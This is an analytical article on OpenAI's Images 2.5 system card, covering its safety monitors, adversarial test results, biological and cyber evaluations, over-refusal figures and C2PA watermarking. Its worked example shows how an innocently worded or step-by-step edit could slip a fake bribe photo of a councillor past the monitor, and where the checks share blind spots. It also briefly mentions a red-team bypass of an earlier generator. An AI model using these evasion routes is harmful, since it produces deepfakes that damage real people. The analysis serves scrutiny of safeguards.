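# OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card: GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare

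## The release and the checks around the two models

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image-generation product, on 8 September 2026. It creates images from written descriptions and edits images that users upload. The seven-page *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, covers the risks OpenAI saw in the release, the tests it ran and the safeguards it built.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, safety tests and safeguards at release. The developer chooses what to disclose about its own product. OpenAI has published system cards for image models since at least 2023, when its *DALL·E 3 System Card* covered testing by outside experts, evaluations of the main risks and countermeasures. OpenAI now publishes the cards on one website, *Deployment safety*, whose stated purpose is to share how deployed models perform in evaluations and which risks the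 company measures.

### Sunburst and Flare

The release consists of two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), describes Flare as the default choice for most applications that outside developers build through the company's programming interface (API). OpenAI claims that Flare makes better images than GPT-Image-2 in half the waiting time, and suggests it for social media content, quick prototypes and high volumes. Sunburst takes longer and gives tighter control across a series of edits. OpenAI aims it at work such as advertising campaigns and polished product pictures.

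Images 2.5 went to users of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex at every subscription tier. Developers choose between the two models by name. The launch post refers to the model in ChatGPT only as "Images 2.5", so users cannot tell from it which model made a given picture. One user on OpenAI's developer forum, replying to the announcement *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, wrote that ChatGPT normally uses Flare and passes complex prompts to Sunburst, but cited no source.

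OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API. This figure predates the new models, so it shows the scale at which the safeguards have to work, not how widely Images 2.5 is used. At that scale, a fault in one image out of a million would affect about 3,000 images a week.

### Earlier and later cards

The September card is part of a series. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) on 25 March 2025, when it built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o. It then released a 1.5 model and, on 21 April 2026, Images 2.0. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 also covers the product's "thinking mode", which adds reasoning and web search to image generation.

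OpenAI writes each card as an update on the previous one. According to the September card, the safety stack of Images 2.5 (the checks around the image model) has the same foundations as that of Images 2.0. The April card relates Images 2.0 to Images 1.5 in nearly the same words. Readers have to go back through earlier documents to learn what those foundations are, and the links to them are incomplete. In the April card, OpenAI links to the addendum for the GPT-4o launch but only to a launch announcement for Images 1.5.

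The addendum is also the most detailed of the three. Unlike either of the 2026 cards, it has separate passages on child safety, living artists' styles, public figures and demographic bias.

Images 2.5 was OpenAI's newest image product for eight weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), the company announced Images 2.6 on 4 November, which can also produce animated GIFs. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI warns in the Images 2.6 card that a violation can come from the movement or order of frames that each look harmless alone. The September card for Images 2.5 had no reason to cover this problem. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still images, and acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect.

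### Realism and likeness

OpenAI names one new risk in the September card. Without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures that pass for genuine records. The company is concerned about political, sexual or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people, places or events. It says such images break its usage policies and that it has protections to help keep them from users.

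The warning under the heading "New Safety Challenges" repeats a sentence from OpenAI's April card, which described Images 2.0 as more realistic than the two earlier models. Apart from the product names, the only change is that "strong protections" became "protections". Neither card includes a measurement of realism, so people outside the company can't tell from them how much the risk grew between April and September.

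A good deepfake must look like the person as well as look real. The launch post is more informative about likeness than the card. In the post, OpenAI claims that subjects from reference photos are more recognisable, that their distinctive features more often survive a change of setting or style, and that the model is better at altering only what the user asked for. These changes improve family portraits, but a forger needs the same properties. A lifelike picture of somebody who merely resembles the target will fool few people who know her, and a face or background that changes from one edit to the next can reveal a forgery.

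Uploaded photos also put more people at risk. From a text prompt alone, a model can draw only faces it learned in training, which OpenAI noted in 2025 that GPT-4o could often do for public figures. With a reference photo, it can draw a neighbour or a classmate just as well. Because Images 2.5 maintains its quality over many rounds of editing, a user could also work towards a forbidden picture in small steps, each harmless on its own. OpenAI does not state in the September card whether its live checks cover each edit separately or the whole sequence.

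The card also does not specify which depictions of real people OpenAI permits. According to the 2025 addendum, OpenAI allowed images of adult public figures at that launch, subject to its general bans on matters such as erotic and hateful imagery, and let them opt out. It did not allow edits to uploaded photorealistic images of children. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written that week by OpenAI's lead for model behaviour, describes the approach as a move away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm. The card does not state whether the specific 2025 rules still applied to Images 2.5, which also matters for the tests because a "violation" is whatever the current policy forbids.

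### Training data

The September card has a short passage on training data, which the April card lacked. OpenAI says it trained both models on publicly available information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It filters this material for quality and to reduce personal information. It also uses safety classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors.

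Very little of this passage is specific to images. It opens with "Like OpenAI's other models" and would fit a text model equally well. The DALL·E 3 card at least stated that OpenAI had trained the model on pictures with their captions, from publicly available and licensed sources.

OpenAI names no dataset or partner in the September passage and gives no quantities. It does not say whether the information users provide includes photos they upload for editing, or what choice those users had. The treatment of personal information is the most interesting point because the product reproduces faces well, but the wording is weak. The company promises to "reduce" such information and leaves unclear whether a recognisable face counts. It reports no test of how well any of the filters work.

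### One request through the safety stack

Suppose a user uploads a press photo of a town councillor shaking hands with a builder and asks for an edit that makes the councillor appear to be taking a bribe. OpenAI lists fabricated or compromising depictions of real people among the cases that need protection, so its safeguards should block this request.

Before a request reaches the image model, OpenAI runs "LLM-based policy checks", in which a large language model (the kind of model that drives a chatbot) judges whether the request violates policy. If so, the system refuses to generate an image. This can catch a user who writes that the councillor should look corrupt. A more careful user might instead ask for "an open envelope with banknotes in her left hand", which is an ordinary thing to want in a picture. OpenAI does not specify whether this first check also sees the uploaded photo.

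The request then enters the image system, where a second model, which OpenAI calls the safety reasoning model or the monitor, checks it. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. It examines all text and images on their way into the image generation tool and blocks generation if any of them violates policy. Because it handles images as well as text, it can catch a forbidden photo that a check of the words alone would miss. OpenAI also describes a combined analysis of image and prompt, meant to find malicious edits. The councillor's case depends on that analysis, because the photo and the sentence about the envelope are harmful only in combination.

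The 2025 addendum describes one such check on uploads, a classifier OpenAI built to sort images into those with no photorealistic person, with an adult, or with a child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children. One in five of the images it labelled as showing a photorealistic child showed something else, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. The September card does not mention this classifier.

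If a request passes both checks, the image model generates the picture. The model can itself avert harm by producing a milder picture than the user wanted. In April, OpenAI said it had trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn adversarial requests into safe pictures. It describes no comparable training for Sunburst or Flare.

Finally, the monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. Only this check can catch content that the user didn't ask for, since an image model fills in many details that the prompt leaves open. A user in the forum thread on *Introducing GPT Images 2.5* describes an unverified case of this. The user says that a suggestive but not explicit prompt for a snake-like creature passed the earlier checks, and that ChatGPT then reported that the image it had created might violate its guardrails on nudity. Other posts in the thread mention a preview that ChatGPT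 shows briefly and then replaces. OpenAI describes the check on the final image but does not mention previews.

In the councillor's case, the last check, on the finished image, is probably the weakest. The picture would show a woman with an envelope, and might contain no sign that the envelope was added. A monitor that sees only the finished image would have to recognise her or guess that the scene is false, whereas one that sees the original photo and the instruction has evidence of the edit. In the April test, the prompt layer caught 60 of 685 violating images that the image layer had missed, so checking the request does add some protection. But the checks are not fully independent, because the same safety reasoning model judges both the inputs and the output. A blind spot in that model could let a picture pass both checks.

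An image that passes these checks reaches the user with hidden marks of its origin. OpenAI also mentions "offline" monitoring, separate from the live checks, but explains it only for biological misuse, where reasoning models and human reviewers look for abuse and the company suspends some offending accounts. It also mentions several evaluation systems for higher-risk categories around minors but does not describe them.

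### How the stack changed

Set side by side, the three documents show OpenAI handing more of the work to models that reason about a policy.

| Stage | March 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the image system | The chat model can refuse | Safety classifiers judge the request | LLM-based policy checks judge the request |
| Text and images going in | Text and image classifiers | Safety reasoning model; image classifiers | As in April, plus a combined analysis of image and prompt |
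| Finished image | Classifiers for child sexual abuse material; safety reasoning model | Safety reasoning model | Safety reasoning model |

In the first column, the reasoning model appears only at the end, as a check on finished images. By April 2026 it also checked the inputs. The September description replaces April's "safety text classifiers" with "safety prompts" and LLM-based checks, which suggests a general language model working from written instructions. Such a model can consider context that a classifier with fixed categories ignores, and a developer can change its instructions without retraining it. OpenAI does not explain the change or publish a comparison of the old and new checks. It also does not say that the text classifiers are gone, and a sentence carried over from April still describes image and text classifiers as part of the stack since the GPT-4o launch.

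The combined analysis is harder to judge. It appears in the September card's overview of the stack but not in April's. However, the monitor already received both text and images in April, and OpenAI describes the input check in identical words in both cards. In another small addition, the monitor's training now covers "prompt intent" as well as content policies. Both changes are consistent with a real effort to stop malicious edits, where the improved likeness of Images 2.5 creates the most danger. The card contains no separate test of edits that would show whether the effort worked.

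The system card mentions only GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst when it introduces the safety stack, which leaves unclear whether the stack also covers Flare. However, OpenAI tested both models with its safety system, and it writes that its biological-risk policy applies to all inputs and outputs of Images 2.5.

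## How often unsafe images got through in testing

OpenAI tested the safety stack with adversarial prompts, which are written to produce images that break policy. It ran the prompts through Sunburst, Flare and, for comparison, Images 2.0. An automated process sorted the results into three outcomes.

If a prompt asks for a gory picture of a stabbing and the model instead draws, for example, two actors with a rubber knife, OpenAI counts the result as a "safe generation". The result is an "unsafe generation blocked" if the safety stack would block the picture from reaching the user, and an "unsafe generation presented" if the model draws the gore and the stack would let it through.

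| Model | Safe generation | Unsafe generation blocked | Unsafe generation presented | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | about 95% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | about 93% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | about 93% |

OpenAI published the first three columns. The catch rate, derived from them, is blocked cases divided by the sum of blocked and presented cases. For Sunburst, that is 21.9 divided by 22.99.

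The percentages come from deliberate attempts to get forbidden images. As OpenAI points out, they do not measure how often such prompts occur in ordinary use, so multiplying 1.09% by the billions of images that users make each week would not show how many unsafe images get through.

### Why more blocking can be a bad sign

The safety stack blocked less of the output from both new models than from Images 2.0, but both also produced more safe images, which left less to block. The card marks the blocked column "higher is better", which makes the new models look worse, even though a model that never produced an unsafe image would score zero.

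The April test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is a more extreme case. In standard mode, 22.0% of the images violated policy, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. The safeguards caught far fewer images in thinking mode, about 5.8% of all images against 21.1%, but the violating images they missed made up almost the same share of all images in both modes (0.84% and 0.87%).

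The catch rate can also mislead. It was 87.5% in thinking mode, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. The check on prompts did especially badly, catching 47.8% of the violating images in thinking mode, compared with 77.2% in standard mode. Training may have removed the blatant violations and left the ones that are hard to recognise. To judge a system, a reader needs to know both how often the model produces unsafe images and what share of them the safeguards stop.

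Adding the blocked and presented columns gives an unsafe share of 24.7% for Images 2.0, 23.0% for Sunburst and 20.6% for Flare. Flare's catch rate is no better than that of Images 2.0, the baseline, so fewer of its unsafe images were presented because the image model produced fewer of them. Sunburst did slightly better than the baseline on both unsafe share and catch rate.

The severity of failures also matters. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two image models from other companies. Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a harmful prompt and draw a safer picture, while Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking and tends to produce highly toxic images when a prompt gets past its filters. OpenAI counts every unsafe image presented as one failure, so its table doesn't show how severe the failures were.

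The blocked column is also ambiguous. In April, OpenAI first identified the violating images and then counted how many its checks would have caught. For September, it defines a blocked case as one where the stack blocked the prompt and the user saw no image. If this includes prompts that would have produced harmless images, the September catch rates are too high.

### Sexual, political and criminal content

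The averages hide large differences between the nine policy areas that OpenAI tested. Three of them show the range:

| Policy area | Model | Safe | Blocked | Presented | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 99% |
| | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 98% |
| Political | Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
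| | Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% | 92% |
| | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% | 90% |
| Wrongdoing | Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| | Flare | 87.3% | 9.4% | 3.27% | 74% |
| | Images 2.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 80% |

Only 10% to 15% of the sexual content prompts resulted in a safe image, and the safeguards blocked almost all the rest.

Political prompts show the opposite pattern, with about 90% ending in a safe picture. The models may have toned down what the prompts asked for, or OpenAI's policy may allow most political images. The card gives no example prompts that would show which explanation is right.

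Wrongdoing had the weakest results of the nine areas. Both new models did slightly worse than Images 2.0, and roughly a quarter of the unsafe images got past the checks. OpenAI calls the category "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing" but does not define it further. The catch rate may be low because an image that helps with a crime can look ordinary, as a forged receipt does.

OpenAI does not report a separate result for fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, the danger it puts first. It includes them under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the system and requests based on images. In that category, Sunburst presented unsafe images for 1.64% of prompts and Flare for 1.53%, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. The rates for deepfakes alone could be much higher or lower.

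### Could the differences be luck?

OpenAI gave each new model and Images 2.0 the same prompts, then compared the paired results using a two-sided exact McNemar test.

Suppose 12 of 1,000 prompts produce an unsafe image with an old model and 8 do with a new one. Five prompts produce unsafe images with both models and 985 produce them with neither, so these prompts don't help tell the models apart. Of the other ten, seven produce an unsafe image only with the old model and three only with the new one. If the models were equally safe, each of the ten would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. Ten coin tosses split seven to three, or more unevenly, about 34% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.34, and the drop from 12 to 8 is weak evidence that the new model is safer. A nine-to-one split would give a p-value of about 0.02.

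OpenAI marked results with an asterisk if their p-value was below 0.05. None of the differences in unsafe images presented had one, overall or in any policy area. That includes both the improvements and the setbacks in wrongdoing.

Twelve results in the other two columns do have asterisks. They come in six pairs, because a prompt that moves from "blocked" to "safe" changes both columns. Flare has four pairs (overall, hate, violence and "Other") and Sunburst has two (overall and hate). In all six, the share of safe pictures rose and the share of blocked ones fell.

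OpenAI made 60 comparisons, across two models, three outcomes and ten rows of results. Even if nothing had changed between the products, about three could have passed the threshold by chance, and OpenAI notes that it did not correct for this. Twelve passed, well above three, but the comparisons overlap, and without the exact p-values nobody outside the company can check which results would pass a stricter threshold.

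### How few images the results rest on

OpenAI gives no sample sizes, but they can be estimated from the rounded percentages. For extremism, the Images 2.0 figures of 76.9%, 20.5% and 2.56% match 30, 8 and 1 out of 39 prompts. The overall figures match 34 unsafe images presented for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0, out of 3,112 prompts, which is the exact number used in April's test.

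These counts are reconstructed, and other sample sizes could produce the same percentages. Applying the same method to all nine areas gives a total of about 3,080 prompts, which leaves about 30 unexplained.

If the reconstruction is right, some of the best results are weak evidence of safety. Neither new model presented an unsafe image on the 39 extremism prompts, but a system that fails on 5% of such prompts would pass all 39 about 14% of the time. Even a true failure rate of 7% would be compatible with the result.

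The small counts also explain the lack of asterisks. In an exact McNemar test, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 unless one model fails on at least six more prompts than the other. The only comparison within a policy area with a gap that large is for violence and gore, where Sunburst appears to have presented three unsafe images and Images 2.0 nine. For wrongdoing, the counts would be seven for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0. OpenAI correctly writes in a footnote that "minor regressions are not statistically significant", but a test this small could hardly have detected them.

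The difference between Sunburst's 34 failures and Images 2.0's 51 has no asterisk, but it would have one if more than about nine prompts had produced unsafe images from both models. So most of the prompts that got an unsafe image from Sunburst must not have gotten one from Images 2.0. Either the two models are vulnerable to different prompts, or the same prompt can give different results on different attempts. In the second case, a user who keeps trying is more likely to get an unsafe image than the table suggests. OpenAI does not report results for repeated attempts.

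### Why the cards do not form a trend

In April, OpenAI found that 27 of 3,112 images from Images 2.0 (0.87%) violated policy and got past both layers of checks. In September, the rate for the same product was 1.64%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have changed the prompts, the policies, the safeguards or the way it judged images. In April, an automated grader judged each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus. The September card does not describe the grader.

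OpenAI retested Images 2.0 in September, and the results suggest that Sunburst is safer than the older model. Images 2.0's 0.87% from April is lower than Sunburst's 1.09%, but the two figures can't be compared because they come from different tests.

The April results also show how many violating images each check caught, which the September card omits. Of the 685 violating images from standard mode, the image check caught 598 (87.3%), the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%), and the two together caught 658 (96.1%). OpenAI has since changed its prompt check, and a second breakdown would have shown whether the new version works better. The September card also has no separate results for thinking mode.

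The Images 2.6 results raise the same problem. According to Arab 48, OpenAI tested the November models on 3,077 prompts and reported that the rate of unsafe images presented was 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare. Both rates are higher than those in the September card, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the new models and their 2.5 counterparts.

Arab 48 does not give the 2.5 figures from that comparison, but they were probably higher than in September. The new percentages correspond to about 53 and 66 images. If Images 2.5 had scored 1.09% and 1.41% again, the gap for Flare would have been significant, and so would the gap for Sunburst if just a few prompts had got unsafe images through both versions. The test, or the safeguards around Images 2.5, had probably changed again within two months.

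### Harmless requests

Neither of the 2026 system cards, for Images 2.0 and 2.5, reports how often the system refuses requests that break no rule. Nobody would use a safety stack that refused every request, even though it would present no unsafe images, so a safety test should also measure these refusals.

In its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI tested the GPT-4o image generator with and without refusals by the chat model. These refusals lowered the rate of unsafe results but raised the rate of wrongful refusals by more. On prompts from outside testers, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. On machine-written test conversations, unsafe results fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.1% to 17.0%.

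The addendum included a third test, with prompts meant to reflect real use across the safety categories. The chat model's refusals made little difference in this test, lowering unsafe results from 7.1% to 6.8% and raising wrongful refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%. The 2026 cards include no similar test. OpenAI says in the September card that it has studied how harms appear in production, but publishes no figures from that work.

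The rise in safe pictures from Sunburst and Flare may mean that users get fewer refusals, but the evidence is only indirect. OpenAI wrote every prompt in the test to provoke a violation, so the test didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, such as a teacher asking for a battle scene for a history lesson.

### Stated limitations and outside tests

OpenAI cautions that the automated labels may contain errors, that varying sample sizes affect precision, and that the findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards as it configured them for the test.

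Grader errors could change the results substantially. By the reconstruction above, the grader labelled about 2,400 of Sunburst's images as safe. If 1% of those labels were wrong, the grader missed about 24 unsafe images, and Sunburst's true figure would be about 1.9% instead of 1.09%. If the grader labelled safe images as unsafe, those errors would lower the figure. OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty by having people check a sample of the labels, but it doesn't report doing so.

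The fixed set of prompts is a limitation because real users whose requests fail can reword them, upload a different photo or split the job into several edits.

No independent test of Images 2.5 appears to have been published. According to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), researchers at the British AI security company Mindgard got an earlier version of ChatGPT's image generator to produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures, and OpenAI said it had acted on their findings.

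## Biological and cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework

The adversarial test dealt with images that break OpenAI's content rules. In a separate part of the September card, OpenAI assesses whether Sunburst and Flare could contribute to much larger harm, such as a biological weapons attack. It does this under its policy for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. The policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

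OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds in each. A model at High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at Critical capability could open a route to severe harm that has no precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. Only High matters for the image models:

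| Category | What a model at High can do |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
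| AI self-improvement | Speed up OpenAI's research as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher would have done in 2024 |

The biological threshold depends on what a model adds to the information a novice could already find, so even an accurate diagram wouldn't count towards it if it only repeated a textbook from 2020. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. The card's biology result is therefore also its only evidence on chemical weapons.

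This assessment doesn't cover deepfakes, the new risk that OpenAI names in the card. The closest category would have been persuasion, which OpenAI moved out of the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. A result below High is therefore not evidence that the models are safe with respect to deepfakes.

### The version in force

The card links to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2 on 15 April. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. It attributed its new approach to an incident involving its own AI systems and the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its language model Astra might be at Critical capability in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging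 Face breach*, reported that the rewrite was already under way.

It doesn't seem to have been finished when the card was published. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement, and the image card did the same a week later. Version 2 was therefore almost certainly in force.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

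### An exam answered in pictures

To test biology and cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI gave the image models questions from its existing language-model tests. For each task, it told the model to draw an image containing a visible "reasoning scratchpad" and a final answer. It graded only the final answer, using the test's existing criteria.

As a harmless example, suppose a cook adds water to 10 ml of syrup to make 100 ml, then takes 10 ml of the mixture and adds water to make 100 ml again. The question is how many times weaker the result is than the syrup. The model might draw a sheet of paper with two lines of working, each showing a tenfold dilution, and "100" at the bottom. The grader checks only the final number, so "100" is marked correct even if the working is nonsense, and correct working gets no credit if the model then writes "10".

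The scratchpad presumably serves the same purpose as in tests of language models, which often do better on hard questions when they write out the steps first. It is unclear whether an image model benefits in the same way, and OpenAI reports no comparison of results with and without the scratchpad.

An advantage of the method is that it reuses existing questions and grading criteria. OpenAI didn't have to invent a standard for what counts as dangerous knowledge in a picture, and it could compare the image models with its language models on the same tasks.

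According to OpenAI, the results indicate that neither Sunburst nor Flare crosses the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. The system card doesn't name the evaluations or publish either model's scores. It also omits the framework's "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. Readers therefore can't tell how close either model came to the High threshold.

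In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations in each tracked category for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise where safety or intellectual property requires it. Keeping dangerous test questions secret is reasonable, but an overall score would hardly help someone build a weapon, and it would show readers how much room is left before the next model reaches High.

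OpenAI didn't test for self-improvement, arguing that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would enable it. The argument is convincing, since an image generator is far from able to do a research engineer's work. But OpenAI's conclusion that it has no evidence of meaningful risk in this category is a weak statement, because it ran no test that could have produced such evidence.

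### From expert review to exam

In April, OpenAI used the same argument to dismiss cybersecurity risk, writing that Images 2.0 couldn't create and run code in a way that would allow attacks to scale. The September card repeats nearly the same sentence but leaves out cybersecurity, which OpenAI tested instead. This is an improvement, because Images 2.0 could already draw dense text, and a person can copy code out of a picture and run it.

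To test biological risk in Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the results and found that, in "limited cases", the images were accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI did not say how many cases there were, but it responded by setting its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology.

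The September result doesn't contradict that finding, because the expert judged whether finished pictures could be useful to a novice, while the exam tested whether a model can answer technical questions. The April review also didn't establish that Images 2.0 had reached High. An image can be accurate enough to help someone and still add nothing to what a novice could have found in 2021, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the expert made that comparison.

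The card reports no repeat of the expert review for Sunburst and Flare. This is the most important gap in the biological assessment, because OpenAI advertises better accuracy and layout in the card's opening paragraph for infographics, the type of picture it gave as its example in April. A second review by the same expert, with the same prompts, would have shown whether the limited cases had become more common.

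The Preparedness Framework separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include testing by human experts and which OpenAI uses to check the automated results. April's review resembled a deep dive, although OpenAI didn't call it one in the card. Such a check is more important for a text exam converted into pictures than for the original exam, because the conversion may have changed what the exam measures.

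### What a drawn answer can miss

When an image contains a wrong answer, the model may not have known the right one, or it may have known it and drawn the text badly. Drawing errors are probably rare in a short answer like "100", but in a long one, such as a laboratory procedure or a piece of code, a few garbled characters could make a correct answer wrong. Any such errors would make the models look less capable than they are. OpenAI could have measured them by giving the models correct answers to draw and counting the mistakes, but it doesn't report doing so.

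A question-and-answer test may also miss how pictures help people. For example, a model might fail a written question about the order of the parts in a bicycle's gear hub but still draw a usable diagram for reassembling it, or answer correctly but draw a diagram that no mechanic could follow. The test could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much a diagram would help a novice, and the biological threshold is about novices.

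The results also depend on how OpenAI set up the models. Under the framework, OpenAI aims to test a model at its strongest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in a version that rarely refuses for safety reasons, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The card doesn't confirm that the image exam met any of these conditions. Even under these conditions, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

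The strongest reason for doubt is that people rarely use an image model alone. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, for example, could turn a basic prompt into what OpenAI called a "well-researched" picture. In such a system, a language model can find the facts, work out the steps and write the labels, so the image model can draw them without knowing any biology. OpenAI's language models are also much more capable than the image model in the tracked areas, and OpenAI had assessed earlier ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High in cybersecurity. The card describes instructions to "the model" and doesn't mention a language model working alongside it in the exam.

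This objection has limits. If the dangerous knowledge comes from a language model, that model's safeguards are the first defence, and the image model adds only presentation. But presentation can matter to a novice, and a check that reads only text would miss instructions written inside a picture. So a low score for Sunburst or Flare alone doesn't make a biological check on images unnecessary.

The cyber result is easier to accept than the biological one. High capability in cybersecurity requires automation, and a model that can only produce pictures can't break into a computer by itself, because a person or another program would have to act on each picture. The biological threshold is about helping a person, which a single good picture could do.

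### Safeguards as if the models were High

OpenAI kept the April safeguards as a precaution despite the September result. This makes the exam's weaknesses less serious, because even if the exam underestimated the models' capability, the protections that OpenAI considers appropriate for a High-capability model in biology would still apply.

In April, OpenAI adapted its existing biological risk policy to images, and it again applies an image-specific version to all inputs and outputs of Images 2.5. The safety reasoning model, or monitor, enforces this policy live, as it does the ordinary content rules.

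OpenAI also sends the monitor's findings to offline review by reasoning models and people, which can lead to account suspension. This slower review can reveal patterns that no single image would show, such as a user requesting one harmless-looking stage of a process each day.

OpenAI tested the monitor on a set of images and found its recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text-based systems for biological risk. Recall is the share of forbidden images that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are forbidden. The card gives no figures for the monitor or the text systems, so a reader can't tell whether the monitor catches 99% of forbidden images or 70%.

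In April, OpenAI reported that the test set had 772 images. The September card doesn't give the size or make clear whether the set was new. Size matters because a smaller set gives a less precise result. If a monitor catches 90% of the forbidden images, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way with 772 images and about eight with 50.

In its April description, OpenAI wrote that the 772 images "fell into this risk category". If all of them were forbidden, OpenAI could use them to measure the monitor's recall but not its precision, because any image the monitor flagged would be correctly flagged. Measuring precision also requires harmless images that look similar, such as a school diagram of a virus. OpenAI may have included some, but neither card describes them.

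Precision in a test can also be much higher than in daily use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 forbidden pictures and 5 harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. If users then request 100,000 biology pictures, of which 100 are forbidden, it flags 90 of those and 999 harmless ones, and its precision falls to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a monitor with an excellent test result could block many biology teachers and students. OpenAI publishes no figures on such mistakes.

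The card also doesn't mention security controls, which OpenAI requires alongside safeguards against misuse for models with High capability in biology. Since OpenAI rated Sunburst and Flare below High, the framework required neither. OpenAI took the precaution voluntarily and could drop it for a later image model that it also rated below High.

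## Marking images with C2PA and SynthID

OpenAI adds two hidden provenance marks to images that pass its blocking checks. Provenance is information about where an image came from and how it was made or edited. One mark is signed metadata attached to the image file, and the other is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. OpenAI describes both in a few sentences in the September card.

### How C2PA works

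The metadata follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include news organisations, camera makers, online platforms and AI companies. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls the record a manifest. For a picture made in ChatGPT, the process would run roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software writes a set of statements about the image, such as which tool created it and what edits the tool made.
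2. The software calculates a hash from the image data. A hash is a short string of characters that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes.
3. The software lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The statements, claim and signature form the manifest, which goes into the image file.
4. A program that reads manifests, called a validator, later calculates the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. It also checks the signature, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

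If someone then repaints part of the picture in ordinary software and keeps the old manifest, the hashes no longer match and the validator reports a problem. Software that supports the standard would instead add a second manifest recording the change. A manifest can also list "ingredients", the earlier files used to make a picture. For an edited press photo, this could be the most useful entry because it could lead a reader to the original. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether its manifests list the photos that users upload.

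According to C2PA's *FAQs*, faking these credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. That is true of the signature, unless someone steals the signing key. A valid signature shows which product signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the record was true when signed.

The list of trusted authorities and the security of the products that sign therefore matter a great deal. C2PA's Conformance Program checks products against the specification and security requirements, and publishes a list of those that pass. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a conforming product must sign with a certificate that traces back to C2PA's official trust list, and that conforming validators must consult the same list. C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026.

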